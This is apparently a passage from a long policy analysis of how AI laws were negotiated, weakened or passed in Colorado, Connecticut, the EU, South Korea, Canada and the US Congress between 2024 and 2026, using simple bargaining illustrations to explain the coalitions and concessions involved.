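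The lawsuit cannot have produced the largest concession, because Rodriguez had already proposed dropping the reasonable-care duty in SB 318, a year before anybody sued. It probably changed how much each side could expect to gain by holding out. Suppose, for illustration, that the 2024 act would cost companies 10 and be worth 6 to consumer and labour groups, while a lighter law would cost companies 3 and be worth 4 to the groups. If p is the chance that the 2024 act takes effect and survives in court, companies prefer the lighter law when 10p exceeds 3, and the groups prefer it when 6p is below 4, so both sides want the deal only if p is between 0.30 and about 0.67. In 2025 the act looked likely to take effect, so its supporters could demand something better, such as joint liability. Once a federal court was involved, they had more reason to settle.

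The threat of companies leaving the state pushed in the same direction. Palantir, a data-analysis company, announced in February 2026 that it would move its headquarters from Denver to Miami, and had compared Colorado's oversight with the European Union's AI Act. The Colorado Chamber Foundation counted a net loss of 34 public-company headquarters since 2022. This does not prove that Colorado's AI act drove companies out, because the act passed two years after the count began and was not yet in force, and Florida's taxes are lower. But a governor who hopes to attract employers could still worry that it would.

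### Why Connecticut's bill failed twice

In 2024 Lamont, like Polis, worried about a patchwork of state laws. He thought nobody yet knew enough about AI to regulate it well, and he wanted states to act together, saying that "you shouldn't have one state doing it". Polis signed Colorado's bill despite this concern, but Lamont threatened to veto Maroney's SB 2. Connecticut's legislature had little reason to spend its last days on a bill that the governor would reject, and SB 2 died when the session ended on 8 May 2024, the day Colorado's legislature passed its version.

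The two states had meant to protect each other from the criticism that they were acting alone, but this made each bill depend on the other. Once Connecticut dropped out, the 16 organisations that wrote to Polis could argue that Colorado was at a "unique disadvantage", and they quoted Lamont in support. Colorado's troubles then gave opponents in Connecticut an example of what could go wrong.

Maroney tried again in 2025. The Senate passed his bill, but the House never voted on it, and Lamont still objected. The two states diverged largely because their governors acted on their doubts differently. Polis let Colorado's law pass and then tried to change it, so companies had to bargain or face the original duties. Because Lamont kept Connecticut's bill from passing, companies there could do nothing at no cost. In the example above, p was zero in Connecticut, and even the lighter law would have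 looked expensive to companies there.

### What Connecticut passed in 2026

SB 5 reached the Senate in April 2026 under the title "An Act Concerning Online Safety". It passed the House 131 to 17 and the Senate 32 to 4 (Broadband Breakfast, *Connecticut Passes Bipartisan AI Regulation Bill*, 2026), and Lamont signed it in late May. He said it "strikes a good balance" between protecting children, treating workers fairly and other aims (MLex, *Connecticut Gov. Lamont signs AI legislation with chatbot, employment provisions*, 2026).

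It is a long bill. DLA Piper's *Unpacking SB5* (2026) describes its 67 pages as a set of separate AI bills linked together, not a broad governance statute. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* counts 39 sections, on subjects that include:

- chatbots that act as companions, with limits on offering them to children
- social media
- software that helps employers make decisions about staff and applicants
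- labels or data that show where digital content came from
- notice of layoffs that involve AI
- protection for whistleblowers at frontier developers
- plans for a "sandbox", where companies could test AI under relaxed rules.

SB 5 therefore covers more subjects than Maroney's earlier bills, but asks less of companies that use AI to make decisions. Its rules on those decisions apply to employment, and no longer to lending, housing or health care. For tools deployed from October 2027, employers must tell workers and applicants about the tools and the personal data that goes into them. Marmor, Serafino and Sisto (2026), lawyers at Holland & Knight, point out that the employment rules require neither risk assessments nor internal governance, and do not mention "algorithmic discrimination", the phrase at the centre of the Colorado lawsuits.

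The bill also addressed Lamont's objection to acting alone. Connecticut was the seventh state to pass a law on companion chatbots, after New York, California, Washington, Oregon, Idaho and Iowa. Whether or not this persuaded him, he could approve the part about children without making Connecticut an outlier. To do so, he also had to approve the hiring notices, which were in the same bill.

Most of SB 5 could probably have passed as separate bills, even though it looks like a logroll. Six states had passed chatbot laws without attaching them to an employer bill, and only 17 of the 148 House members who voted opposed SB 5. Almost every legislator can explain a vote to protect children from a chatbot. Bundling may have mattered most for less exciting provisions such as whistleblower protection, because employees of frontier developers have few natural allies in Connecticut.

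Bundling can also unite opponents, as in the earlier example of employers and developers, but SB 5 avoided this by requiring little of each group. Maroney got a broad package passed only after he removed the part that would have given employers, lenders and hospitals a common reason to fight it.

### Who had to be won over

In Colorado, several groups changed position between the hearings on the original law and those on its replacement. The 2026 positions come from the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB26-189* (2026).

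| | May 2024 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado Hospital Association | Asked for changes | Supported |
| Colorado Technology Association | Asked for changes | Supported |
| ACLU of Colorado (civil liberties) | Asked for changes | Supported |
| Colorado Chamber of Commerce | Asked for changes | Asked for changes |
| Boulder Area Labor Council | Opposed | Asked for changes |

Nobody testified against the 2026 bill. Hospitals had the clearest reason not to, because the new law exempts health-care organisations covered by the federal privacy law HIPAA from nearly all its duties, except when they make decisions about employment. Hospitals must still give patients a general notice that they use advanced technology, and must offer an explanation and human review to patients who ask for financial help. The law gives no right to an explanation or human review to patients whose treatment depends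 partly on software. The exemption therefore deprived the public of a protection, which is a sign of the hospitals' influence.

Lenders and schools got easier ways to comply instead. A lender can usually rely on the notices that federal credit law already requires, and a school can use its existing procedures for student records. Holland & Knight (2026) describes these sector terms as "absent or underdeveloped" in the 2024 act. The public loses less under these terms than under the hospital exemption, because a rejected borrower still gets a notice. The rules for schools also cover universities, but no university is on the witness list for either hearing, so there is little sign that universities drove the changes.

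Unions and consumer groups got less than they wanted from the 2026 bill, though the teachers' union supported it. Consumer Reports and a local of the Communications Workers of America asked for amendments, but the bill had too many votes for their objections to stop it. Legislators from both sides of the earlier fight co-sponsored it, including Baisley, who had tried to delay the 2024 act, and Titone, who had talked until midnight to save it. Rodriguez told CBS News (2026) that his original law was "pretty aggressive" and that he was "maybe a little bit ahead of my time".

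Developers gained most on liability, the question that had ended the 2025 talks. The new law divides fault between developers and deployers according to how much each contributed, and creates no new joint liability. A developer is responsible under these rules only when a customer used its product as intended. In the example of the $1 million award, the software company would normally pay $300,000. In return, a software company can no longer use its contract to make deployers pay for the company's own discrimination. The 2024 letter had promised to shift the burden from small users of AI to developers, but the final law leaves deployers with most of the work of notifying, explaining and reviewing.

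The opposition was broad mostly because it included firms that use AI. Of the 16 organisations that wrote to Polis in 2024, five represented lenders, card companies or payment firms, and others spoke for hospitals and advertisers. They gave him reason to treat the act as a burden on the whole economy, and the law that replaced it dealt with several of them sector by sector. Yet the 2024 act had passed despite their objections, and by Rodriguez's account many businesses would have accepted the 2025 compromise. Technology companies rejected it, and it collapsed overnight. This account comes mainly from legislators who blamed the technology companies, but the liability terms in the 2026 law support it.

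Connecticut's sponsors addressed small firms' concerns before those firms could become opponents. Small businesses there will not be liable when an outside hiring company uses AI on their behalf, according to legislators in the Connecticut Hospital Association's *Daily News Clip* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Connecticut’s Lamont Signs AI Law With Employer Notice Mandate* (2026) reports that employers who buy their own software can arrange for its developer to provide the required notices. A restaurant owner who fills a vacancy through an agency therefore has almost nothing to do under SB 5. Colorado's 2024 act, by contrast, left many ordinary businesses worrying about a compliance programme for two years.

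## Comprehensive laws in the European Union, South Korea and Canada

Connecticut's SB 5 covers many subjects but imposes few requirements on any one group. The European Union, South Korea and Canada each attempted a more ambitious law that would cover AI across the whole economy. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024 and South Korea passed its AI Basic Act later that year, while Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) died in January 2025 without a final vote. Omnibus bills can therefore pass, but both successful laws delayed many of their costs, and European companies used the delay to negotiate lower costs.

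### How the AI Act divided the burden

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The act needed approval from the European Parliament, which voters elect, and the Council, where ministers from the 27 member governments vote. It is a regulation, so it applies directly in every member state. Companies had some reason to want it, since they might otherwise have faced 27 national laws. The act sorts uses of AI by risk.

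| Tier | Examples | What the law requires |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Social scoring; software that infers employees' emotions at work | A ban, with narrow exceptions |
| High-risk | Software that ranks job applicants or assesses borrowers; AI safety parts in lifts and medical devices | Risk management, documentation, human oversight and an assessment before sale |
| Transparency | Chatbots and image generators | Telling people that they are dealing with AI, and labelling its output |
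| Everything else | Spam filters and video games | Almost nothing beyond a general duty to train staff |

Most companies use only systems in the bottom row, so they had little to oppose. The high-risk duties fall mainly on the makers of the systems and more lightly on the employers, banks and hospitals that use them.

Exemptions removed other sources of opposition. The act does not cover military or national security uses, which mattered to the governments voting on it. It also excludes research done before a product goes on sale, and it gives small firms simpler paperwork and lower fines. Car and aircraft makers mostly follow their own sectors' safety laws, which are meant to incorporate the act's requirements over time. The national security exemption removes some protection for the public, while the treatment of cars and aircraft mostly changes which law provides it.

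### The late fight over general-purpose models

The Commission wrote its proposal before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The proposal regulated uses of AI and had few rules that suited general-purpose models. In June 2023 Parliament added duties for the developers of such models. That November, shortly before the final negotiations, France, Germany and Italy circulated a paper opposing binding rules for these models. The three countries wanted developers to follow codes of conduct, with no penalties at first.

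Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany were young companies that hoped to compete with American developers. Complying with binding rules would have taken them money and time, while the benefits would have gone to people across the EU. Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, describes a general pattern of this kind, in which governments use AI rules to promote national interests and companies try to influence the rules for their own benefit. The three governments may also have sincerely believed that it was too early to regulate models, which would have led them to write much the same paper.

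France, Germany and Italy were one government short of being able to block the law. The Council usually approves a law if at least 55% of the governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population, vote for it. The three countries have about 47% of the population, so the law could not reach 65% without them. But a group that blocks a law on population must include at least four governments. Parliament had a weakness too, because elections were due in June 2024 and a new Parliament might not have wanted the same law.

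The negotiators settled in December 2023 after three days of talks. Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it and publish a summary of its training data. Developers must also test models, reduce risks and report incidents, but only for models with "systemic risk". The act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, has such risk. Developers can use a code of practice to show that they comply, as the three governments had wanted, but the duties are binding and the Commission can impose fines. Publishers of open-weight models below the threshold are exempt from some of the paperwork, which suited Mistral. All 27 governments accepted the text in February 2024, and Parliament passed it the next month by 523 to 46.

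### Who asked for a delay

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024) came into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties were set to begin in stages. The bans started in February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose models that August. Most other rules were due in August 2026, including those for stand-alone high-risk systems such as hiring software. The rules for high-risk AI inside products were due a year later.

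This order put the rules that affected the fewest companies first. Hardly any legitimate business depended on the banned practices, and only a few companies trained large models. The high-risk duties, which applied to manufacturers, software firms, banks and employers, came last. That made the law easier to pass, but the early stages did little to win support for the later ones. In Dewatripont and Roland's account, a good first step creates support for the next. A maker of hiring software, however, gains nothing from the rules on chatbot developers.

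In June 2025 Poland suggested pausing implementation of the AI Act, and the Czech Republic asked for a delay of at least two years, according to IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline*. A month later 46 executives, from companies including Airbus, ASML, Lufthansa, Mercedes-Benz and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause on the rules for general-purpose models and high-risk systems (The Sun Malaysia's *European companies urge EU to delay AI rules*). Most of the named companies are large European firms that don't develop frontier AI. The Commission at first refused a general delay (Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door*), but that November it proposed one as part of a wider programme to simplify EU law.

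The official reason was that preparations were late. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, says that companies still lacked technical standards for how to comply and that member states had been slow to set up authorities. Enforcing the duties on time would therefore have cost more than legislators had expected.

EDRi's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025), which 43 consumer, human rights and other organisations signed, argued that industry was mainly responsible for the delay in standards it was complaining about. Employees of technology companies do much of the work on European standards, so the companies that would have to pay for compliance could influence when it began. The letter does not show that anyone worked slowly on purpose, and companies did not control how quickly governments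 appointed regulators, but they did have an incentive to delay the standards. The Commission's original proposal would have started the duties after the Commission judged the standards ready, or on a final date at the latest. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates, which gave the standard-writers less influence over the timing.

### What the Omnibus changed

The governments and Parliament agreed on the new dates early. The Council took its position on 13 March 2026 and Parliament followed on 26 March, by 569 votes to 45. According to Conventus Law, the remaining dispute concerned AI in products that already had to meet other safety laws. Many in Parliament wanted to take these products out of the AI Act. Table.Media's *Industrial AI* (2026) reports that the member states rejected any weakening of the rules on industrial AI, although Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, had told manufacturers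 at a trade fair that he would free them from AI regulation. The EU AI Act Newsletter's *Trilogue Breakdown* (2026) notes that Merz's coalition partner disagreed with him.

Talks broke down in late April after 12 hours, three months before the high-risk duties were due to begin. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green member of the European Parliament, complained that companies which "did their homework" now faced "regulatory chaos" (Foo (2026), in *EU countries, lawmakers fail to reach deal on watered-down AI rules*). These companies might have defended the original dates, since they had already paid to meet them, but the executives who wanted a pause were far more visible.

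The approaching deadline made it risky to hold out for a wider exemption. Suppose, for illustration, that the delay was worth 10 to manufacturers, exempting machinery would add 1, and exempting all regulated products would add 4. Accepting the machinery exemption would give them 11. If p is the chance that holding out would lose them everything, including the delay, holding out is worth 14 × (1 − p) on average, which exceeds 11 only if p is below 3/14, or about 0.21. Each failed meeting in spring 2026 made a missed deadline more likely.

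On 7 May the negotiators agreed to take machinery out of the AI Act's direct scope after Siemens and ASML called for this, according to Foo's *EU countries, lawmakers clinch provisional deal on watered-down AI rules*. They also agreed to ban AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, in response to images produced by xAI's chatbot, Grok. The Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk duties would have started.

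| | Original AI Act | After the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| AI in machinery | AI Act applies directly | Machinery law applies, and the Commission must add equivalent requirements by August 2028 |
| Labels on output from generators already on sale | August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
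| Staff knowledge of AI | Employers must ensure a sufficient level | Employers must take measures to support it |
| Sexual images without consent; child sexual abuse material | No specific ban | Banned from 2 December 2026 |

The delay will last much longer than 16 months for some products. If a company sells at least one unit of a high-risk system before the start date, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. A hiring tool launched in November 2027 could therefore be exempt for years, while an identical tool launched that December would have to comply from the start. Companies now have a reason to release products before the date and to avoid redesigning them afterwards.

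Makers of medical devices, toys and lifts gained less than makers of machinery, because the Commission can exempt them from particular AI Act requirements only where their sector's own law protects people equally well. This addresses the complaint about having to comply twice and keeps the protection in place. The machinery exemption should have the same effect if the Commission writes the equivalent requirements on time.

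The ban on sexual images gave people who cared mainly about protection a reason to vote for the delay. Parliament's chief negotiators both mentioned the ban when they defended the deal. One of them, Michael McNamara, described the Omnibus as a way to extend deadlines while strengthening protections where possible (European Parliament's *AI Act*). The other, Arba Kokalari, spoke of "pressing the pause button on the AI Act". The ban had little effect on companies that make ordinary AI products, so supporters of the delay gave up almost nothing by accepting it.

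Parliament approved the Omnibus in June by 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions. HowTheyVote.eu's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* breaks the vote down by political group. The three large centrist groups supplied 338 of the votes in favour, and 35 of the 46 Greens who voted also supported it. Most of the opposition came from the Left group, where 31 of 41 voted against. Three groups on the right accounted for 135 of the abstentions. According to Pisonero Hernàndez's *European Parliament to vote on Tuesday on simplifying EU rules*, one of them, the Patriots for Europe, had proposed rejecting the deal, while another, the European Conservatives and Reformists, wanted narrower duties.

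Outside Parliament, 127 civil society groups and unions had asked the Commission to drop its wider plans for digital law (epicenter.works, *Joint Open Letter on European Digital Omnibus*). In April 2026, 41 organisations and experts urged the EU to reject the AI Omnibus, warning that people would lack timely protection from biometric identification and AI in schools (EDRi, *Open Letter*, 2026). Businesses welcomed the delay but had wanted more for industrial AI (Table.Media, *Trilogue outcome on the AI Omnibus*, 2026).

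The staged dates let companies renegotiate costs, much as the deferred date in Colorado did, though there is little sign that legislators planned this. The high-risk duties had not begun and were postponed. The duties for general-purpose models had already begun, and they survived even though the executives had asked to pause them. The Omnibus did weaken one duty already in force, the staff training required since February 2025. The two sets of duties also differed in whom they affect, since the model rules apply to a few developers, most of them American, whose complaints carry less weight with European governments. The EU kept far more of its law than Colorado did. The high-risk requirements remain in the law, and companies would need another amending law to avoid them in 2027.

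### South Korea: regulation combined with industrial support

A member of South Korea's National Assembly first proposed an AI framework law in July 2020. The Assembly elected in 2024 merged 19 bills into one with the agreement of both main parties, according to Asia Business Daily's *Not the End but the Beginning*. The science and technology committee unanimously approved the merged bill on 26 November, according to Yulchon, a Korean law firm. The full Assembly passed it on 26 December by 260 votes to 1, with three abstentions.

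President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law between those two votes, and the Assembly impeached him. The crisis does not explain the agreement, because the committee had approved the bill a week before the declaration. The large majority still mattered because the acting president who replaced Yoon could have vetoed the bill, as Yoon had done with many opposition bills (IAPP's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*). Overriding a veto requires two-thirds of the members present, or 176 of the 264 who took part in the December vote.

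The bill imposed duties on AI companies and offered the industry money and services. OECD (2026) lists support for research, data infrastructure, industrial clusters, small firms and start-ups, alongside duties of transparency, safety and accountability for high-risk and generative AI. The law also set up a national AI committee and a safety institute. The support resembles compensation for the duties. Because both were in one statute, companies had less reason to fear that a later majority would take the whole programme away. But the law does not fix how much money companies will receive, which still depends on each year's budget.

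The South Korean law's penalties are also small, with a maximum fine of 30 million won, or about $20,000. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, for breaking the high-risk rules, so a company with revenue of €10 billion could owe €300 million. A Korean company that expects subsidies and faces such a small fine has little reason to pay to lobby against the law. The public funds the subsidies through taxes, but the cost to each person is too small to organise against. The near-unanimous vote for the Korean law is therefore weak evidence that an omnibus bill with expensive duties could pass.

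The law took effect on 22 January 2026, a year after the government published it. The science ministry then added a grace period of at least one year before it would impose fines. The Assembly had already amended the law in December 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*, the changes included a wider role for the national AI committee and a legal basis for AI research institutes. These changes expanded the parts of the law that promote AI, whereas the EU's amendments mainly postponed or lightened duties. Companies may ask for similar relief in Korea when the grace period ends, but they would gain little because the fines are so low.

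### Canada: an AI act inside a privacy bill

The Canadian government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) in June 2022 as one of three proposed statutes in Bill C-27. The other two would have replaced a privacy law nearly 25 years old and created a tribunal for privacy cases. AIDA would have regulated AI systems in commercial use, with the strictest duties for "high-impact" systems, but it left most of that category for the government to define later. Companies and civil society groups therefore had to debate the bill without knowing whom it would cover.

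Mondaq's *The Demise of the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA)* reports that many people were surprised to find AIDA in a privacy bill, and that the government had held no significant consultation beforehand. South Korea's package gave companies subsidies in return for accepting duties, but Canada's combined two sets of duties that fell largely on the same companies, which brought AIDA few new supporters. AIDA also came last in the bill, and because committees normally work through a bill in order, a dispute over privacy could delay the AI provisions even if everyone agreed on them.

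The House of Commons industry committee was still going through C-27 clause by clause when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation on 6 January 2025 (AI Governance Tracker's *Parliament prorogued*). Parliament was prorogued, which ended its session, and unfinished government bills died, including narrower ones on cybersecurity and online harms. An earlier government bill on online harms had died in 2021 (Fasken, 2025). Splitting C-27 would not have saved an AI bill that was still in committee that day, though a separate bill might have moved faster in the previous two and a half years.

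The Liberals won the April 2025 election under Mark Carney and reintroduced the cybersecurity provisions that June, but not AIDA. Evan Solomon, the new minister for AI, promised less emphasis on regulation and more on the technology's economic benefits. In December 2025 the government introduced a bill to make it a crime to share sexual deepfakes without consent, but by the end of that year it had not introduced a new general AI bill. The provinces and federal departments have also acted separately. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What's Next After AIDA?* cites Ontario's Bill 194, which covers AI in the public sector, and the federal Treasury Board's rules for government departments.

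### How the institutions differ

The three systems give opponents different opportunities to stop a bill.

| | European Union | South Korea | Canada, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can propose a law | Only the Commission, with few exceptions | The government or any ten members | The government or any member, but the government controls most of the time |
| Approval needed | Parliament and a weighted majority of governments | One chamber | Two chambers |
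| Veto | None by a single leader | The president, subject to an override | None in practice |
| Party discipline | Moderate | Strong | Strong, but the governing party had no majority |
| Unfinished bills | Usually survive an election | Lapse after four years | Lapse when the session ends |

The number of veto points alone does not explain the results. Canada has few formal veto points, and a majority government can usually pass whatever its members support, but the Liberals had no majority and needed another party's votes in the House and in committee. Party discipline hurt the bill because opposition members also voted together. A dispute over unrelated government documents also blocked ordinary business for most of autumn 2024. In South Korea, the opposition controlled the Assembly and the president's party controlled the veto, so both sides had a reason to negotiate before the vote.

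Unfinished bills also face different deadlines in each system. The EU's AI Act took more than three years to become law, longer than Canada's C-27 survived, but a prime minister's resignation could not end the EU process. Korea's first proposals lapsed with the old Assembly in May 2024, but the new Assembly passed a merged law within seven months. A bill's lapse was therefore only a temporary setback where the parties agreed on its content.

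The Commission's monopoly on proposing laws helped keep the AI Act together. Members of Parliament and governments could amend the proposal, but they could not introduce a popular part of it as a separate law and leave the rest to fail. Any member of the US Congress can do this, and several committees may claim parts of a comprehensive bill. The monopoly also lets the Commission stop a narrow proposal. In 2025 it withdrew its AI Liability Directive, which was meant to help people sue over harm from AI, although the far broader AI Act had already passed.

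The same monopoly protected the act for a time, because opponents could not change the high-risk dates until the Commission proposed a change. They first had to persuade the Commission, rather than the public or a majority in Parliament. Once the Commission changed its mind, the amendment became law in about eight months, while the original act had taken more than three years.

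## Two federal votes of 2025: the TAKE IT DOWN Act and the moratorium on state AI laws

In 2025 the US Congress passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a narrow law against publishing sexual images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. The House vote was 409 to 2. Two months later the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a clause from a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, championed both the act and the clause, and Meta and Microsoft supported both, so neither his support nor theirs can explain why only the act became law.

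### What the TAKE IT DOWN Act requires

The *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) makes it a crime to knowingly publish certain intimate images of identifiable people online. It covers AI-generated images, which it calls "digital forgeries", if a reasonable person could not tell them from real ones. When the victim is an adult, prosecutors must show, among other things, that the publication caused harm or was meant to. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the victim is under 18. Threatening to publish such an image is also a crime.

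The act also gave websites and apps that mainly host users' posts a year to set up a way for victims to request removal. After a valid request, a platform has 48 hours to take the image down and must make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. Email services and broadband providers are exempt. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began enforcing these duties on 19 May 2026. It has warned 12 companies offering "nudify" tools, which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude, that they appear to have no removal process. The companies could pay up to $53,088 per violation.

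### Who gained and who paid

It was easy to see who the TAKE IT DOWN Act would help. Elliston Berry was 14 when a boy at her school used AI to make sexual images of her, and Snapchat refused for nearly a year to remove one. Ortutay (2025), in *Take It Down Act, addressing nonconsensual deepfakes and ‘revenge porn,’ passes*, reports that Cruz credited the bill to a visit from Berry and her mother. Melania Trump also lobbied for it. Supporters of a frontier safety law have no comparable witness for a hearing.

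Platforms had little reason to resist, since the large ones already had staff and software to take down prohibited posts. The Senate Commerce Committee's *TAKE IT DOWN Act Passes the House, Heads to President Trump’s Desk* lists more than 120 supporting organisations, including Google, TikTok, X and the US Chamber of Commerce. The new federal crimes do not displace other relevant law, so state governments lost nothing either. Nearly every state already had a law against publishing intimate images without consent, and 30 explicitly covered sexual deepfakes.

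Much of the remaining burden falls on people who post lawful images. Suppose a platform thinks a removal request has a 10% chance of being valid, and that the FTC would penalise one wrongful refusal in 100. Leaving the image up would cost the platform about $53 on average (0.10 × 0.01 × $53,088), which is more than it earns from most images. Removing the image costs almost nothing, because the act protects platforms that remove images in good faith, even if the images were lawful. The platform will usually remove it.

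The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, expected this result, especially at small companies that cannot afford to check each request. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which helps victims of online abuse, also had "serious reservations". It feared that platforms might have to remove a journalist's photographs of a topless protest, or police pictures of a subway flasher. Only two House members, Republicans Thomas Massie and Eric Burlison, voted no, according to *House OKs Anti-‘Revenge Porn’ Bill Backed by Melania Trump* (Caldwell, 2025). Massie called the bill "ripe for abuse".

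These objections had little effect on the vote, although they were not weak. People whose lawful posts might be removed are scattered, and most do not know it will happen to them, so they are as hard to organise as the people a catastrophe law would protect. The near-unanimous vote shows that no organised group stood to lose from the bill, although some individuals might.

Legal questions about the act remain open. The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) notes that the highest courts of six states have upheld laws against publishing intimate images without consent, but most of those laws had no removal requirement like the federal one. The act's removal section mentions only "intimate visual depictions" and not "digital forgeries". A court could therefore conclude that platforms need not remove AI-generated images, though the act's definitions suggest that they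 must.

The TAKE IT DOWN Act was narrow and had no organised opponents, but it still needed more than one attempt. The Senate passed it unanimously in the previous Congress, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz-Klobuchar Bill to Protect Teenagers from Deepfake ‘Revenge Porn’*, but that Congress ended before the bill was enacted. It became law after Cruz and his Democratic co-sponsor, Amy Klobuchar, brought it back.

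### A ten-year ban inside a budget bill

In May 2025 the House passed President Trump's "big, beautiful bill", a package of tax and spending measures, by 215 votes to 214. One clause would have barred states from enforcing most laws on AI models and automated decisions for ten years. House leaders allowed no separate vote on the clause, so a Republican who disliked it could stop it only by voting against the president's main bill.

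Supporters of the moratorium had a serious argument about cost. Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* counted nearly 100 state AI laws in force and nearly 1,000 more under consideration. Companies that operate nationally have to work out which laws apply to them, and Cruz and his allies argued that this hindered American firms competing with China. According to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025), the moratorium was the top priority for major technology companies including Microsoft and Meta. Trump's technology advisers Michael Kratsios and David Sacks also wanted it. But the clause would have suspended state rules without replacing them with federal ones.

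Budget reconciliation lets the Senate pass a bill by a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes, but its rules exclude provisions that do not affect federal spending or revenue. A plain ban on enforcing state laws would have been vulnerable to that rule. The Senate Commerce Committee's version, released on 5 June, instead attached the ten-year moratorium to $500 million of new money for a federal broadband programme. States that enforced their own AI rules would have been ineligible for that money.

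The Senate's version therefore offered the states a kind of compensation, but only $10 million each if the $500 million were divided equally. None of it would have gone to the parents, artists or consumers whom the state laws protected. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, later estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that this figure rests on the association's own assumptions. If the gain were even a tenth of that, it would be 120 times the $500 million offered, and supporters could have afforded to give the losers far more.

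### Why the carve-outs did not split the opposition

Opponents of the moratorium included legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now*. Consumer groups, parents and AI safety advocates also opposed it. In the Senate, the most important opponent was Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, whose constituents include Nashville's music industry. She worried that the moratorium would block state laws on children's safety and on imitations of artists.

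Over the last weekend of June, Cruz and Blackburn agreed to cut the moratorium from ten years to five and exempt some state laws. The exemptions covered child online safety and artists' rights over their likeness, according to Particle.news' *Senate Votes 99-1 to Restore State Authority Over AI Regulation*. They matched what Blackburn had asked for, and could have separated the groups with the most sympathetic cases from the rest.

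| Opponents | What they stood to lose | What the compromise gave back |
|---|---|---|
| Parents and child-safety groups | State laws on children's safety online | An exemption for those laws |
| Musicians and other performers | State laws against imitating a voice or face | An exemption for those laws |
| Governors and state legislators | Power to regulate AI | That power five years sooner |
| Attorneys general | Power to enforce state AI laws | That power five years sooner |
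| Consumer groups | State laws on automated decisions | Those laws five years sooner |
| AI safety advocates | Frontier laws such as New York's, which had just passed the legislature | Those laws five years sooner |

Most of the coalition had no reason to accept the compromise. A governor who wanted to keep control over AI gained little from an exemption for two subjects, and five years is a long wait for anyone worried about rapidly improving models. The groups that did get exemptions had reason to doubt them, because an exempted law still could not place an undue burden on AI systems, and courts would have had to decide what counted as one. IAPP's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through* quotes Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, who said the compromise "does nothing to protect kids or consumers".

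Suppose that parents value their state's child-safety laws at 10 and see a one-in-five chance that courts would read the exemption too narrowly to save those laws. The compromise then leaves them 2 worse off on average, and even an exemption that was certain to hold would leave them no better off. If the bill had also contained a federal children's law worth 5 to them, they would have been 3 better off on average and might have left the coalition.

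Congress had passed little that could replace the state laws. Its only significant AI law protecting the public was the six-week-old TAKE IT DOWN Act, which does not deal with what a chatbot says to a child. Newser's *Big Bill's AI Regulatory Ban Was Shot Down 99-1* reports that Blackburn, speaking on the Senate floor, found it "frustrating" that Congress had not legislated on online privacy or on deepfakes of artists, and said that the states had.

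The deal lasted about a day after it became public. By the end of 30 June, Blackburn was sponsoring an amendment with Cantwell, the Republican Susan Collins and the Democrat Ed Markey to remove the moratorium altogether. The Senate voted on it at about 4:30 the next morning, according to *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025) by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep the moratorium.

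The margin overstates opposition to the moratorium. Tillis cast the only vote against the amendment, so Cruz must have voted to delete his own proposal. Senators who expected to lose had nothing to gain from a recorded vote against child-safety laws, and still wanted the rest of the budget bill to pass. Republicans held 53 seats, so four of them could have joined every Democrat to remove the clause. The result shows that supporters had given up by the early morning, but not how many senators would have accepted the moratorium if Blackburn had stood by the deal.

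The two chambers' procedures may explain the clause's defeat as much as the senators' opinions do. The clause survived in the House, where members could not vote on it separately. It failed in the Senate, which debates budget bills in a long session called a vote-a-rama, where any senator can force votes on one amendment after another. As in the earlier example of parents and creators, a bundle stays intact only if its leaders can prevent separate votes on its parts.

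### The defence bill

Republicans tried again with a different bill within five months. Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported on 19 November that they were promoting language to block state enforcement and hoped to add it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill that Congress treats as must-pass. This attempt also failed, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House releases AI policy framework focused on state regulations, power generation* (2026).

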